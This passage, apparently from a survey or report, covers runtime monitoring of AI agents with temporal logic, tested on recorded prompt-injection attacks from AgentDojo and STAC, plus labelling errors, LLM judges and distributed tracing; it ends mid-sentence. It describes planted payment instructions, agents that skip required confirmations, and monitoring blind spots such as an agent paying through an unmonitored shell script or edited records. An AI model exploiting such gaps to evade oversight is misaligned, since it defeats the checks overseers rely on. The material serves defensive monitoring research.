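Kekatos and colleagues used MonPoly to check a rule that an agent may export an object o only with recent consent. The violation formula is:

export(o) ∧ ¬ ONCE≤24h consent(o)

They wrote a short log about object 1 and ran the tool on it. The table shows what the monitor has stored when it reaches each verdict.

| Hour | Event | Stored consent | Verdict |
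|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | consent(1) | object 1, age 0 | no violation |
| 12 | export(1) | object 1, age 12 | no violation |
| 48 | export(1) | none | violation for object 1 |
| 50 | consent(1) | object 1, age 0 | no violation |
| 60 | export(1) | object 1, age 10 | no violation |

The three exports are identical, so a rule that checks only the current call must either accept or reject all three. An LTL rule that checks earlier events but not elapsed time would accept all three, because under that rule the consent at hour 0 never expires.

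The paper's text requires a consent "less than 24 h old", but its MonPoly formula also accepts a consent that is exactly 24 hours old. The difference probably doesn't matter for an export, but anyone writing a formal rule has to decide such details.

How the log groups events can also change a verdict. MonPoly treats all events in one log entry as simultaneous, and ONCE includes the current entry. If a logging program puts an approval and a payment into the same entry, the payment passes even if it happened before the approval.

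Two further rules in the same study involve elapsed time. One limits how often an agent may operate a device within six hours, and the other requires an authorisation less than eight hours old. MonPoly gave the expected verdicts for both, but the researchers wrote the logs for these tests themselves because the recorded runs they had collected contain no timestamps. The tests show that the language can express such rules and that the tool evaluates them correctly, but they don't measure how often agents break them.

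### Replaying recorded attacks

For their main experiment, Kekatos and colleagues checked, offline, runs that other researchers had published from AgentDojo, in which a user gives an agent a task and an attacker plants an instruction in an email or other text that the agent reads. The main results use 6,803 runs of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o without defences, of which 6,680 contained a planted instruction and 123 were benign. According to AgentDojo's labels, the agent carried out the attacker's instruction in 1,931 runs.

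The second collection, STAC, contains 483 attack chains. In each chain, calls that look harmless on their own lead up to a harmful final step. STAC has no benign runs, so it can't show how often a rule raises false alarms.

The researchers wrote five generic rules, each requiring earlier approval for one type of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing settings and operating devices. They counted a run as flagged if it violated at least one rule.

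On AgentDojo, the rules flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks, or 70.1%. They also flagged 36 of the 123 benign runs. This gives a benign firing rate, the share of benign runs on which a monitor reports a violation, of 29.3%. With so few benign runs, the 95% confidence interval extends from 22.0% to 37.8%. The results differ widely between AgentDojo's four groups of tasks:

| Tasks | Successful attacks flagged by any of the five rules | Benign runs flagged by any of the five rules |
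|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Workspace (email, calendar and files) | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| All | 70.1% | 29.3% |

In banking, the rules catch nearly every successful attack but also flag about four out of five ordinary tasks. Blocking every flagged run would stop most of the agent's ordinary work, so Kekatos and colleagues recommend using the generic rules to choose which runs a person should review, not to block runs automatically.

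On STAC, the rules flagged the harmful final step in 347 of 483 chains (71.8%). The other 136 chains end in actions outside the five types, such as changing a calendar entry. MonPoly, VeriMon, DejaVu and a program the researchers wrote all produced the same count of 347, which is good evidence that they evaluated the formula correctly. However, all four read the same prepared log, so their agreement is no evidence that the log represents the runs correctly or that the rule is sensible.

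The results varied widely by model. Across 22 models in the AgentDojo collection, the rules flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks and between 16.7% and 34.8% of benign runs. The AgentDojo agents are also old, and current agents can work on much longer tasks than GPT-4o could. Longer runs give a rule more opportunities to fire, which could well raise the share of benign runs flagged.

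### Why the generic rules flagged types of action

The AgentDojo figures look like a test of temporal logic, but the temporal part of the rules had no effect. Each AgentDojo run contains exactly one user message, which states the task at the beginning. The agent then works alone until it has finished. Nobody can respond to a proposed action, and none of the 68 tools in the collection asks for or gives approval. In a trace without approvals, "ONCE approved" is false at every event, and the rule collapses:

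G (pay → ONCE approved) becomes G ¬pay

The monitor therefore checked whether the agent ever moved money, deleted something or took another listed action. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts.

This also weakens the researchers' claim that the rules give early warning of attacks. In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier. But if the user had asked the agent to send an email, sending it would have triggered a rule even without an attack. Some of the early warnings may therefore be false alarms about the user's own task.

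### Checking whether the payee is known

Two further rules do use the history of a run. Kekatos and colleagues describe a pair of banking runs in which the agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the inbox contains an invoice, and the payment goes to an account that also appears in the past transactions. In the attacked run, an email asks the agent to "pay the March difference" to an account that appears only in that email. A rule about types of action flags both runs. The following rule flags only the attacked one:

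G ∀p (transfer(p) → ONCE known_payee(p))

A payee counts as known if its account number appeared earlier in the trace in a payment's sender or recipient field. A similar rule for email requires the recipient to have appeared in a field such as a contact entry or a list of participants. Each row of the next table covers one rule on one group of tasks, so the numbers are not comparable with those for all five rules together.

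| Single rule | Tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment without approval | Banking | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Payment to unknown payee | Banking | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Data sent out without approval | Workspace | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| Email to unknown recipient | Workspace | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

In banking, the payee rule cuts false alarms by almost half and lowers detection by about nine percentage points. The email rule has a smaller effect on both. Because the benign samples are so small, the difference in false alarms is five runs in banking and two in workspace.

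To get larger samples, the researchers combined the benign runs of all the models in AgentDojo. The payee rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 banking runs, and the email rule removed 37 in 1,376 workspace runs. They report extremely small p-values for both results, but these are less informative than usual because the new rules can fire only where the old ones did, so every change had to be an improvement. The effect sizes are more useful. The false alarm rate fell by about 11 percentage points in banking, compared with 20 for GPT-4o alone, and by less than 3 in workspace.

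A company would also run several rules at once, which reduces the benefit of the new ones. When the researchers put both new rules into the set of five, the benign firing rate across all four groups of tasks fell from 29.0% to 24.2%, while detection barely changed (69.9% to 69.4%). Many benign runs that no longer triggered the payment or email rule still triggered another one. The starting figures differ slightly from those above because this comparison includes runs without tool calls.

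The payee rule wrongly flags the first payment to every genuine new supplier. Exempting payees that a person has explicitly approved would solve this, but AgentDojo has no approvals with which to test the exemption. The rule also depends on a trustworthy payee history, so an attacker who can plant a false entry can defeat it (see the section on provenance).

### Would a hand-written rule do as well?

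A sceptical engineer might reply that nobody needs a special logic for this. A short script can keep a set of known payees and do two things at each event:

known ← known ∪ payees listed in this event

violation, if this event pays p AND p is not in known

The engineer is right about this rule, because the script does the same work as MonPoly's table and gives the same verdicts. Kekatos and colleagues concede that a hand-written rule with memory could perform their checks, and their own Python program flagged the same 347 STAC chains as the formal monitors. The case for MFOTL therefore has to rest on how easily people can write, check and reuse rules, not on what it detects.

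More complicated rules leave more room for error. For the consent rule, a script that stored only whether consent had ever been given would miss the violation at hour 48. One that stored only the time of the first consent would catch it but raise a false alarm at hour 60. A script needs more state to handle withdrawals, counts and overlapping time limits, and it has to manage that state correctly. In MFOTL, each of these takes a short change to a formula, and the same tested program evaluates every formula.

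Some systems keep the rules propositional but let the propositions refer to stored values and counters, as *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) does. For example, a proposition can be true when a field in the current call equals a value saved earlier. A rule can then compare a payment with the latest approved payee. But if three approvals are outstanding at once, a single stored value can't represent them, and the engineer needs a set or a table again.

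There is less evidence about ease of use than about speed. In 2015, Basin and colleagues compared their logic, extended with sums and counts, with two database languages on rules for detecting fraud. Their tool was faster than the database PostgreSQL but slower than STREAM, a system for processing live data. They also concluded that the logic suited the task better, because the database languages required engineers to encode the temporal reasoning by hand. That conclusion is plausible, but they designed the logic themselves. None of these studies measures whether engineers make fewer mistakes when they write rules for agents in MFOTL.

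A formal monitor also can't correct mistakes made before it receives the log. Kekatos and colleagues had to fix two errors, both in the step that sorts tools into types, which the next section covers. For a company with one or two simple rules, a well-tested script is probably enough. A common language becomes more attractive when there are dozens of rules or when auditors need to read them. The company can also use scripts in production and compare their verdicts with VeriMon's on random traces. Schneider and colleagues found errors in other monitors this way.

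### What the recorded runs leave out

To find out which rules the collections could support, Kekatos and colleagues counted how often the runs contain the necessary information:

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| Real timestamps | none | none |
| State before and after the action | none | none |

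They also found no timestamps in R-Judge, the third collection they examined. Without timestamps, a monitor can determine the order of calls but can't check a 24-hour limit.

The approval count for STAC covers only tools with names that suggest an approval. Users can also give permission in ordinary messages, so the researchers searched those too. A loose search found possible approvals in 70 of the 483 chains, and a stricter search found them in 39. But the approval came before the harmful step, where it could have affected a rule, in only 3 chains. STAC's attacks work by getting the agent to take that step without returning to the user.

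For comparison, the researchers examined 1,980 runs from tau-bench, in which agents handle airline bookings and retail orders for simulated customers. Its instructions require the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing any data. Runs average about seven user messages. In 1,039 runs (52.5%), the user gave permission before the agent made a change, always in reply to an agent message that contained no tool call. This share ranged from 46.5% to 65.4% across combinations of task type and model.

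This shows that AgentDojo lacks approvals because of how the benchmark works, and that agents' traces can contain them. Still, not every tau-bench run would satisfy an approval rule. About 88.7% of its runs change data, and roughly two in five of those have no recognisable permission beforehand. Either the agent skipped the confirmation or the user gave it in words that the search missed, and the count doesn't show which. Tau-bench also has no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many an approval rule would catch. Kekatos and colleagues suggest combining tau-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks in one collection.

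They also propose that future collections record twelve fields for every event. The payment to Alder Print might look like this:

| Field | Possible value for event 7 |
|---|---|
| timestamp | 3 March, 14:32:07 |
| actor | invoice agent |
| tool | send_money |
| action | payment |
| object | invoice 118 |
| recipient | account ending 4471 |
| source | past payments, event 4 |
| approval_id | the approval at event 6 |
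| session_id | the run's identifier |
| state_before | invoice unpaid |
| state_after | invoice paid |
| trust_domain | company's bank records |

The timestamp lets a monitor check the 24-hour rule, and the approval identifier links a payment to one approval. The list has no separate field for an amount, so to check a rule that ties an approval to 1,840 euros, the monitor must also read the arguments of the call or look up the approval. Most of these values are easy to record when the agent calls a tool.

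If AgentDojo added an approval field but kept its single-message format, the field would be empty in every run because nobody would have the opportunity to approve anything. Tau-bench's users do give permission, but none of its 26 tools records an approval, so the permission appears only in messages such as "yes, go ahead". Before a monitor can use such a message, another program has to recognise it as an approval and work out which action it refers to.

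## Turning text and tool calls into propositions

A program that recognises "yes, go ahead" as an approval is an example of a labelling function, or labeller, the component that turns an agent's text and tool calls into the propositions in a rule. Alamdari and colleagues define it as a map from the history of a run to the propositions that are true at its latest step:

L : (I × O)⁺ → 2^𝒫

Here I is the set of possible inputs to the agent, O is the set of its possible outputs, and 𝒫 is the set of propositions in the rules. L receives the whole history because the latest message is sometimes not enough. "Yes, go ahead" approves invoice 118 only if the message before it asked about invoice 118.

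The definition leaves open how L works. For a tool call, one line of code may be enough: "pay" is true whenever the agent calls send_money. For free text, L can be a keyword search, a trained classifier, a language model or a person. In every case, the monitor reads only the labels. If hₖ is the history up to step k, the verdict after n steps is

M(L(h₁), L(h₂), …, L(hₙ))

Every verdict on an agent therefore depends on the labels. If they are wrong, even a monitor that works perfectly can report no violation when the agent broke the rule.

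### A soundness theorem and its premise

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC, their monitoring algorithm, is sound if the labelling function is perfect, meaning it never assigns a wrong proposition or omits a relevant one. TRAC applies formula progression to these labels. Under this condition, for any LTL formula and any history, no continuation of the run can overturn a verdict of "violated" or "satisfied".

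The proof is short because, with perfect labels, TRAC is an ordinary three-valued monitor. The difficult part is the premise. Suppose a labeller makes a mistake at 1% of steps, independently at each step. The probability that a run of 100 steps contains at least one wrong label is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Reducing the error rate to 0.1% lowers this to about 10%, but a run of 1,000 steps brings it back to 63%. So the theorem's premise will usually be false for long runs.

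### Which wrong labels change the verdict

Many wrong labels do no harm. The approval rule, (¬pay) W approved, uses two propositions, so the labeller assigns 16 labels in the eight-event invoice run. The table shows the effect of exactly one wrong label in either this run or the six-event version without the approval request and reply.

| Run | Single errors that change the final verdict | Harmless errors |
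|---|---|---|
| Approval at event 6, payment at event 7 | "pay" wrongly true at any of events 1–5, or "approved" missed at event 6 | 10 of 16 |
| Payment at event 5, no approval | "approved" wrongly true at any of events 1–5, or "pay" missed at event 5 | 6 of 12 |

The dangerous errors cause a false alarm in the approved run and hide a violation in the unapproved run. Many of the harmless errors come after the verdict is final. If each of the 16 labels in the approved run has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the probability of at least one error is about 15%, but the probability of a false alarm is about 6%.

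Other rules are more sensitive to labelling errors. "Never pay a blocked supplier" is never permanently satisfied during a run, so a wrong label at any step can trigger a false alarm. If the labeller has a 1% chance at each step of wrongly reporting such a payment, the monitor will flag 63% of harmless 100-step runs.

One wrong label can permanently settle the verdict, so Alamdari and colleagues also offer a version of TRAC that restarts the rule after each final verdict. This version can count violations, so a user can treat an isolated one as possible noise. But in the invoice run, the approval at event 6 satisfies the rule and restarts it, so the payment at event 7 wrongly counts as a violation. To avoid this, the labeller must treat "approved" as a state that remains true after event 6.

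Engineers faced unreliable observations long before language models. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson and Logan, 2026) mentions messages from a Mars mission that arrived out of order and drones whose monitors engineers had to adjust by hand because telemetry was lost. The paper proposes a logic for reasoning about what a monitor can establish from noisy observations.

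### Labelling tools by keyword

In the AgentDojo and STAC experiments, Kekatos and colleagues labelled tools by searching their names for keywords. For example, "delete" in a name meant a destructive action, and "confirm" meant an approval. To test this method, they sorted 54 tool names by hand without looking at the detection results. The keyword labels exactly matched the manual ones for 47 names, or 87.0%. The keyword search found all seven destructive tools but only four of the six that send data out.

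An earlier keyword list caused a worse error because it included "ack", intended to match acknowledgements, which also matched "slack". 595 calls that added people to Slack or removed them were therefore counted as approvals, and each one suppressed every later alarm in its run. Correcting this raised detection of successful attacks in the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%. Another keyword, "transaction", matched tools that only look up past transactions, so reading an account's history counted as moving money.

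These errors were not independent, because a keyword labeller makes the same mistake every time the same tool appears. It can therefore label most runs correctly but get a whole category of them wrong. The 63% calculation is a poor guide to how such a labeller performs, and an average accuracy such as 87.0% doesn't show which rules its errors will affect.

The researchers then repeated their experiments with different ways of assigning types to tools:

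| Tool types | Successful AgentDojo attacks flagged | Benign AgentDojo runs flagged | STAC chains flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords (the main results) | 70.1% | 29.3% | 71.8% |
| Hand-assigned types for the 54 tools, keywords for the rest | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |
| Keywords, ignoring tools that match several types | 69.0% | 26.0% | 61.7% |

A fourth mapping, which added the missed types but kept the keywords' mistakes, gave the same results as the hand-assigned types.

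Correcting the labels made false alarms much more common. The rules flag every risky action in AgentDojo, so when the labeller correctly labels more tools as risky, the rules also flag more ordinary work. Better labels can't fix a rule that needs more information than the trace contains.

### Language models as judges and as labellers

A language model can also do both the labeling and the temporal reasoning. Given a trace and a rule in English, it reports whether the agent broke the rule. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. Alamdari and colleagues compared judges with language models that only label events and leave the temporal reasoning to a monitor.

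They used three simulated environments, in which agents deliver 20 packages by truck, cook a meal, or measure a temperature in a science laboratory. The agents received rules such as "If you take an item, you have to examine it in the next step", and sometimes broke them. The researchers then checked the resulting logs in four ways:

- A judge received the log and the rules.
- A judge also received one to three examples of compliance and violation for each rule.
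- A judge received those examples and a perfect list of the true propositions at each step.
- A language model labelled each step, and TRAC, in the version with restarts, computed the verdicts.

The score was F1, averaged over 40 runs. F1 combines the share of reported results that are correct with the share of actual results that are found. Labelling plus monitoring scored highest in all three environments. Small labelling models matched or beat much larger judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving the judges perfect labels did not reliably improve their scores, which suggests that the judges struggled more with the order and timing of events than with recognising them.

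The six models used as labellers were 98–99% accurate in the laboratory, 87–99% in the kitchen and only 77–79% with the trucks. The method still won with the trucks, which fits the point that many wrong labels are harmless. Accuracy there barely differed between a 7-billion-parameter model and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests that the difficulty lay in the propositions or in the text the labellers received. For example, whether a space in a truck is free depends on earlier loading and unloading.

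The comparison somewhat favours the monitor. The researchers obtained the correct answers by running the same monitor on perfect labels, so a judge that interpreted an ambiguous English rule differently lost points. They also chose only rules that LTL can express, which excludes the questions judges are best suited to.

### Testing temporal reasoning on its own

To separate temporal reasoning from labelling, Alamdari and colleagues generated traces in which every step lists a random animal, shape, colour and number. Recognising an event is trivial in these traces, and a model can't guess what comes next from knowing, say, that payments usually follow invoices. The simple rule required event A to occur and event B to occur at some later step:

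F (A ∧ X F B)

The complex rule had 16 alternative sequences of events. Half of the traces satisfied the rule, so random guessing would be right half the time.

In one test, the distance between the events grew from 1 to 1,000 steps. On the simple rule, smaller models began to fail at a distance of about 10 and fell nearly to chance, while the strongest models stayed accurate. On the complex rule, the strongest models also got worse with distance. Results were similar in another test, where each model checked between 1 and 20 rules at once. More events per step also lowered accuracy. Stating the rule more precisely, or adding its LTL formula, did not reliably improve accuracy.

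Longer distances also meant longer traces, so the first test can't show whether distance or length caused the errors. The models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are much weaker than current ones and had to answer without tools, so today's models may well handle the same traces better. A judge that can run code could write a small monitor and apply it to its own labels, which is the method that did best in the comparison.

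### What judges can assess

Judges have a large practical advantage because they don't need a formal rule. A company can ask a judge whether the agent was polite to a supplier or told the truth about a late payment, neither of which can be determined from a list of tool calls. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) has its judge check whether the agent stayed within the user's request and, separately, whether it did anything unsafe even with permission. The approval rule can't be used for the second check because any approved payment satisfies it.

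Kekatos and colleagues applied their five generic rules to R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records labelled as safe or unsafe. The rules flagged 71 of 301 unsafe records (23.6%) and 44 of 270 safe ones (16.3%), which is little better than flagging records at random. Most of the harm was in the content of messages, such as leaked private information or unsafe advice, so a monitor could not detect it from the sequence of actions.

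An engineer could add a proposition for such harm and write "never leak private data", or G ¬leak. But the difficult part is detecting a leak, which the labeller does, so the temporal logic adds almost nothing. Combining the two is more useful when a judgement about content is one part of a longer rule, such as "after a supplier disputes an invoice, do not pay it until a person has replied". *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a system called TemporalGuard that combines them by turning chat messages into propositions and checking temporal rules over them.

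Newer studies suggest caution about judges. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared six judging methods on five language models and found that none was consistently best. A judge that misclassifies even 10–15% of runs can substantially change how agents rank. *BabelJudge* (2026) includes a test for "argument blindness", a judge's failure to detect that a tool received the wrong values. A judge with this flaw could miss a wrong account number entered by the invoice agent, while a monitor that compares account numbers would catch it.

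Judges and simple checks can also disagree about the same property. Elkoussy and Perez tested whether agents' answers about program code were grounded in what their tools had returned. A pattern-matching check accepted an answer if every file name, identifier and number in it appeared in some tool output. It accepted 20.9% of answers, while a language model judge accepted 6.4%. The two agreed on 77.6% of runs, but because both rejected most answers, they would have agreed on about 75% even if their decisions had been unrelated.

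Elkoussy and Perez conclude that passing the pattern check was necessary but not sufficient for the judge to accept an answer. Their figures don't support this. The rates imply that the judge accepted about 4% of answers that the pattern check rejected, and these were more than half of all the answers the judge accepted. The pattern check is also flawed because it accepts any refusal that mentions no names or numbers, so neither method is a safe standard for measuring the other.

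### Errors in translating the rule

Even when every label is correct, the verdict can be wrong if the formula doesn't express what the company meant. A mistake in the formula can also do more damage than an occasional wrong label, because it affects every run in the same way.

Language models can now write many of these formulas. In *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, Cohen and Peled (2024) asked GPT-4 to translate 30 English sentences into past-time temporal logic, and it translated 28 correctly. With the same prompt, GPT-3.5 translated 13 correctly. In one error, it applied a "whenever" condition to a single event instead of to every event. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) collected 450 formulas from six newer models for 15 requirements taken from real software documents.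 After checking the formulas by hand, they concluded that general-purpose models are becoming viable assistants for this work.

Small words cause some of the trouble. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes an aerospace requirement in which GPT-4o read "unless" as a simple negation, although it meant "until a condition occurs". A similar slip with "no payment unless approved" could produce

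G (¬approved → ¬pay)

This formula requires the approval and the payment to happen at the same event. If "approved" is true only at event 6, the formula flags the payment at event 7 of the compliant invoice run.

The formula must also use the propositions that the labeller produces. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), where models had to use a given set of propositions, GPT-4o translated 14.7% of requirements correctly with five examples, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15.4%. A specialised system reached 27.8%. The general models often wrote valid formulas with wrong or invented proposition names. They are older than the models Newcomb and Ochoa tested, which probably explains part of the gap between the two sets of results. Naming errors are easy to miss. If a rule requires "payment_authorised" but the labeller only reports "approved", the required proposition is false at every event and the monitor flags every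 payment.

Some requirements are too unclear to have a correct translation. *LTLGuard* (2026) found a benchmark requirement containing the words "if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover", which its researchers could not understand even with the reference formula. A person has to rewrite such a requirement before anyone can formalise it.

Elkoussy and Perez avoid translation by having experts write rules directly in terms of tool calls, but they did not study what happens when an expert writes the wrong rule. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, warns against accepting specifications written by language models at face value. But the people who know what the company wants often can't read temporal logic.

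One way around this is to test the formulas on example traces. Cohen and Peled asked GPT-4 to write short traces that satisfy or violate each English sentence. It got 78 of 90 satisfying traces and 85 of 90 violating traces right. For the two sentences it had translated incorrectly, five of the six satisfying traces were still correct, so running the formulas on them could have exposed the mistakes. An accountant could do the same check by marking a few short invoice runs as acceptable or unacceptable and comparing the answers with the monitor's verdicts.

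## Distributed tracing and the order of events

Correct labels and a correct formula are of little use if the record of a run is incomplete. The invoice agent may run on one machine while the approval and payment services run on others, each with its own log. Distributed tracing, which software companies use to find slow or broken services, joins these logs. It can also supply a monitor with events, but how engineers record, select and order those events can change the verdict.

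### Spans and the context that links them

Modern tracing largely follows Dapper, a system built at Google. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) described it after Google had used it for over two years. A single web search could involve thousands of machines, and even experienced engineers routinely guessed wrong about why a search was slow.

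Dapper's basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a name, a start time and an end time. Each span has its own identifier and a trace identifier, which it shares with all other spans from the same request. Every span except the first, the root, also has the identifier of its parent, the span that caused it. These parent links connect the spans into a tree, which is the distributed trace.

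The invoice run might produce the following spans, leaving out the calls to the language model:

| Span | Parent | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. invoke_agent invoice_agent | none | 14:31:40 | 14:32:10 |
| B. execute_tool read_inbox | A | 14:31:43 | 14:31:44 |
| C. execute_tool find_payments | A | 14:31:48 | 14:31:49 |
| D. execute_tool request_approval | A | 14:31:52 | 14:32:05 |
| E. execute_tool send_money | A | 14:32:07 | 14:32:09 |
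| F. transfer (in the payment service) | E | 14:32:08 | 14:32:09 |

The payment service can record E as the parent of F only if it receives the identifiers with the request. Engineers call this context propagation. Dapper attaches the identifiers to the thread doing the work, and Google's library for calls between programs sends them with each call. On the web, the W3C Trace Context standard defines the traceparent header for them. Business Tech Navigator describes its use in following requests through orchestrators, tool calls and several models.

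### What OpenTelemetry records about agents

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains a common format for traces, along with software that produces them. The names of spans A to E come from its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which also covers creating an agent and retrieving documents. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a separate type of span for calls to a model, which generate a response or request a tool call. A model can request a payment that the surrounding program never executes, so a monitor for payments should read the execute_tool span. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, and version 1.41 added a span for a whole workflow.

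Every invoke_agent span must include the operation type and the model's provider. It should also include the agent's name and a conversation identifier if available. The conventions recommend recording settings and token counts as well.

These conventions are not yet stable. OpenTelemetry marks the attributes specific to generative AI as "Development", and only general ones, such as error type or server address, as stable. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. The conventions were still unstable in October, when *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進* (Fngi, 2026) warned that a dashboard can silently lose data after an update renames an attribute. A monitor that selects spans by attribute can lose data in the same way. For example,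 version 1.37 replaced gen_ai.system with gen_ai.provider.name, so a filter for the old name would find nothing in new traces.

The spans also leave out the content of messages and the agent's instructions unless developers choose to record them. Dapper likewise recorded the names of calls but not their data, because the data could contain information that engineers were not authorised to see. Privacy is a good reason for this default, but the missing content creates a problem for the labelling functions described in the previous section. If a manager approves a payment by writing "yes, go ahead", the trace shows that a model call took place but not what the manager wrote. The labeller can't detect the approval, so the monitor reports a violation when the agent pays.

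### From spans to events

A distributed trace is a tree with no rule attached, unlike an execution trace, which is the sequence that a monitor checks against a rule. One distributed trace can cover several agents, and one run can produce several distributed traces if the trace context is lost.

To check the approval rule, a program has to convert the tree into a sequence. The safest method is to turn each tool span into two events, a call at its start and a reply at its end, and sort the events by time. Spans B to E become the eight events of the invoice run. The converter ignores A and F because the rule does not concern them.

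A simpler converter produces one event per span and has to choose between the start and the end. Suppose the agent requests approval at 14:32:00 and, without waiting, sends the money at 14:32:03. The approval arrives at 14:32:06 and the payment finishes at 14:32:09. The agent has broken the rule, but only one of the four possible choices reveals it:

| Time used for the approval | Time used for the payment | Resulting order | Verdict |
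|---|---|---|---|
| start, 14:32:00 | start, 14:32:03 | approval, payment | no violation |
| end, 14:32:06 | end, 14:32:09 | approval, payment | no violation |
| start, 14:32:00 | end, 14:32:09 | approval, payment | no violation |
| end, 14:32:06 | start, 14:32:03 | payment, approval | violation |

The converter should generally record a permission at the end of its span, when the agent has received it, and record an action that needs permission at the start of its span. This can cause a false alarm if the payment tool itself waits for the manager's approval before transferring anything, because the payment's span then starts before the approval arrives. The converter must also read the reply to a permission request, because a refused request also produces a complete span.

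The clocks of different machines may disagree. If the approval service's clock is five seconds fast, it could stamp an approval given at 14:32:04 as 14:32:09, which is later than the payment at 14:32:07. A converter that uses this timestamp causes a false alarm. Dapper's analysis tools limit such errors by using the fact that a server receives a request after the client sends it, and replies before the client gets the answer. The agent sent its request at 14:31:52 and had the answer by 14:32:05, so the approval must have happened between those times, before the payment.

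Spans can also arrive late. In Dapper, the median delay between recording data and storing it centrally was under 15 seconds. About three quarters of the time, 98% of the data arrived within two minutes, but the rest of the time collecting that share could take many hours. An online monitor that treats the order of arrival as the order of events may wrongly conclude that a payment was made before it was approved. Waiting for late spans avoids this error but delays the check until after the payment has gone through.

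### Sampling, lost context and missing tools

As with wrong labels, a missing approval record causes a false alarm under the approval rule, and a missing payment record hides a violation. Under a different rule, losing a record can have the opposite effect. If the agent must not pay after a manager withdraws an approval, losing the record of the withdrawal hides a violation.

Many tracing systems keep only a sample of requests. When Google traced every request to a web search cluster, average latency rose by 16.3%, so Dapper's first production version recorded about one request in 1,024. Sigelman and colleagues argue that this is enough for busy services, because any notable pattern that occurs once will occur thousands of times. This makes sense for diagnosing slow searches, but not for finding a rare unapproved payment. Suppose the invoice agent makes 20 such payments in 20 separate runs.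 The probability that a one-in-1,024 sample includes any of them is

1 − (1023/1024)²⁰ ≈ 0.02

Sampling whole runs causes missed violations but no false alarms, while sampling individual spans can cause both. If every span had an independent 50% chance of being kept, a quarter of compliant runs with one approval and one payment would lose the approval but keep the payment, which would trigger a false alarm. Half of the runs with one unapproved payment would lose the payment, so the check would miss the violation. During collection, Dapper keeps or discards all spans in a trace together. It computes a number between 0 and 1 from the trace identifier, which all the spans share, and keeps them only if the number is below a set limit.

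An invoice agent probably doesn't need sampling. Sigelman and colleagues note that services with dozens of requests per second can trace every one with acceptable overhead, and few companies pay dozens of invoices per second. The milliseconds that tracing adds would also be negligible next to the seconds a language model takes to respond.

Lost context can mislead a monitor even when the system keeps every span. If the approval service doesn't receive the identifiers, it starts a new trace, and any record of the approval that only this service makes goes there. A monitor that reads one trace at a time then finds a payment without an approval and raises a false alarm. This could easily happen when a manager approves by email the next morning. Dapper had similar problems with programs that passed work between threads in unusual ways, and developers of 40 C++ and 33 Java applications had to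 add some of the propagation by hand. Dapper also sometimes linked unrelated events. If such an error attaches another invoice's approval to the invoice run, a rule that doesn't compare invoice numbers misses an unapproved payment.

The company can repair a broken link by joining traces on an invoice number or an approval identifier, which is one of the twelve fields that Kekatos and colleagues propose. But sampling by trace identifier then becomes unsafe again, because the system may keep the payment's trace and discard the approval's.

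The third failure is an uninstrumented tool, meaning that no code produces spans for it. If this is the approval tool, the monitor raises a false alarm for every approved payment, and somebody will soon notice. If it is the payment tool, the monitor never reports a violation, just as it wouldn't if every payment had been approved. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) similarly notes that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting.

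Such gaps are likely because instrumenting each new framework takes substantial engineering time, as OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether AI agents can do much of this work. A monitored agent may also bypass the instrumented tools. If it can run shell commands, it could write a script that contacts the bank directly, and the trace would show a shell command instead of a payment.

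In October, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of a tool that helps with part of this problem by capturing traces from running Linux programs without changes to their source code. The traces could show that a script contacted the bank, but checking a rule about payees also requires the account number and the amount. A simple additional check is to compare the number of payments in the traces with the number on the bank statement.

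Someone who can edit the records can create the same gaps deliberately. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 works and found little reporting of tamper-evident traces.

### Why several agents have no single order of events

Now suppose the company divides the work between two agents. The approver checks and approves invoices, and the payer sends the money. Each agent's own events have a definite order. Only messages establish an order between one agent's events and the other's, because one agent must send a message before the other can receive it.

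The events in a distributed trace form a partial order, in which event e comes before event f if a chain of local steps and messages leads from e to f. If no chain connects them in either direction, neither comes before the other in this order. Two agents that each take ten steps without exchanging messages have 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 possible combined sequences. A log sorted by time contains one of them, and small clock errors can change which one.

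Even a log with perfect clocks can hide a failure. Consider this case:

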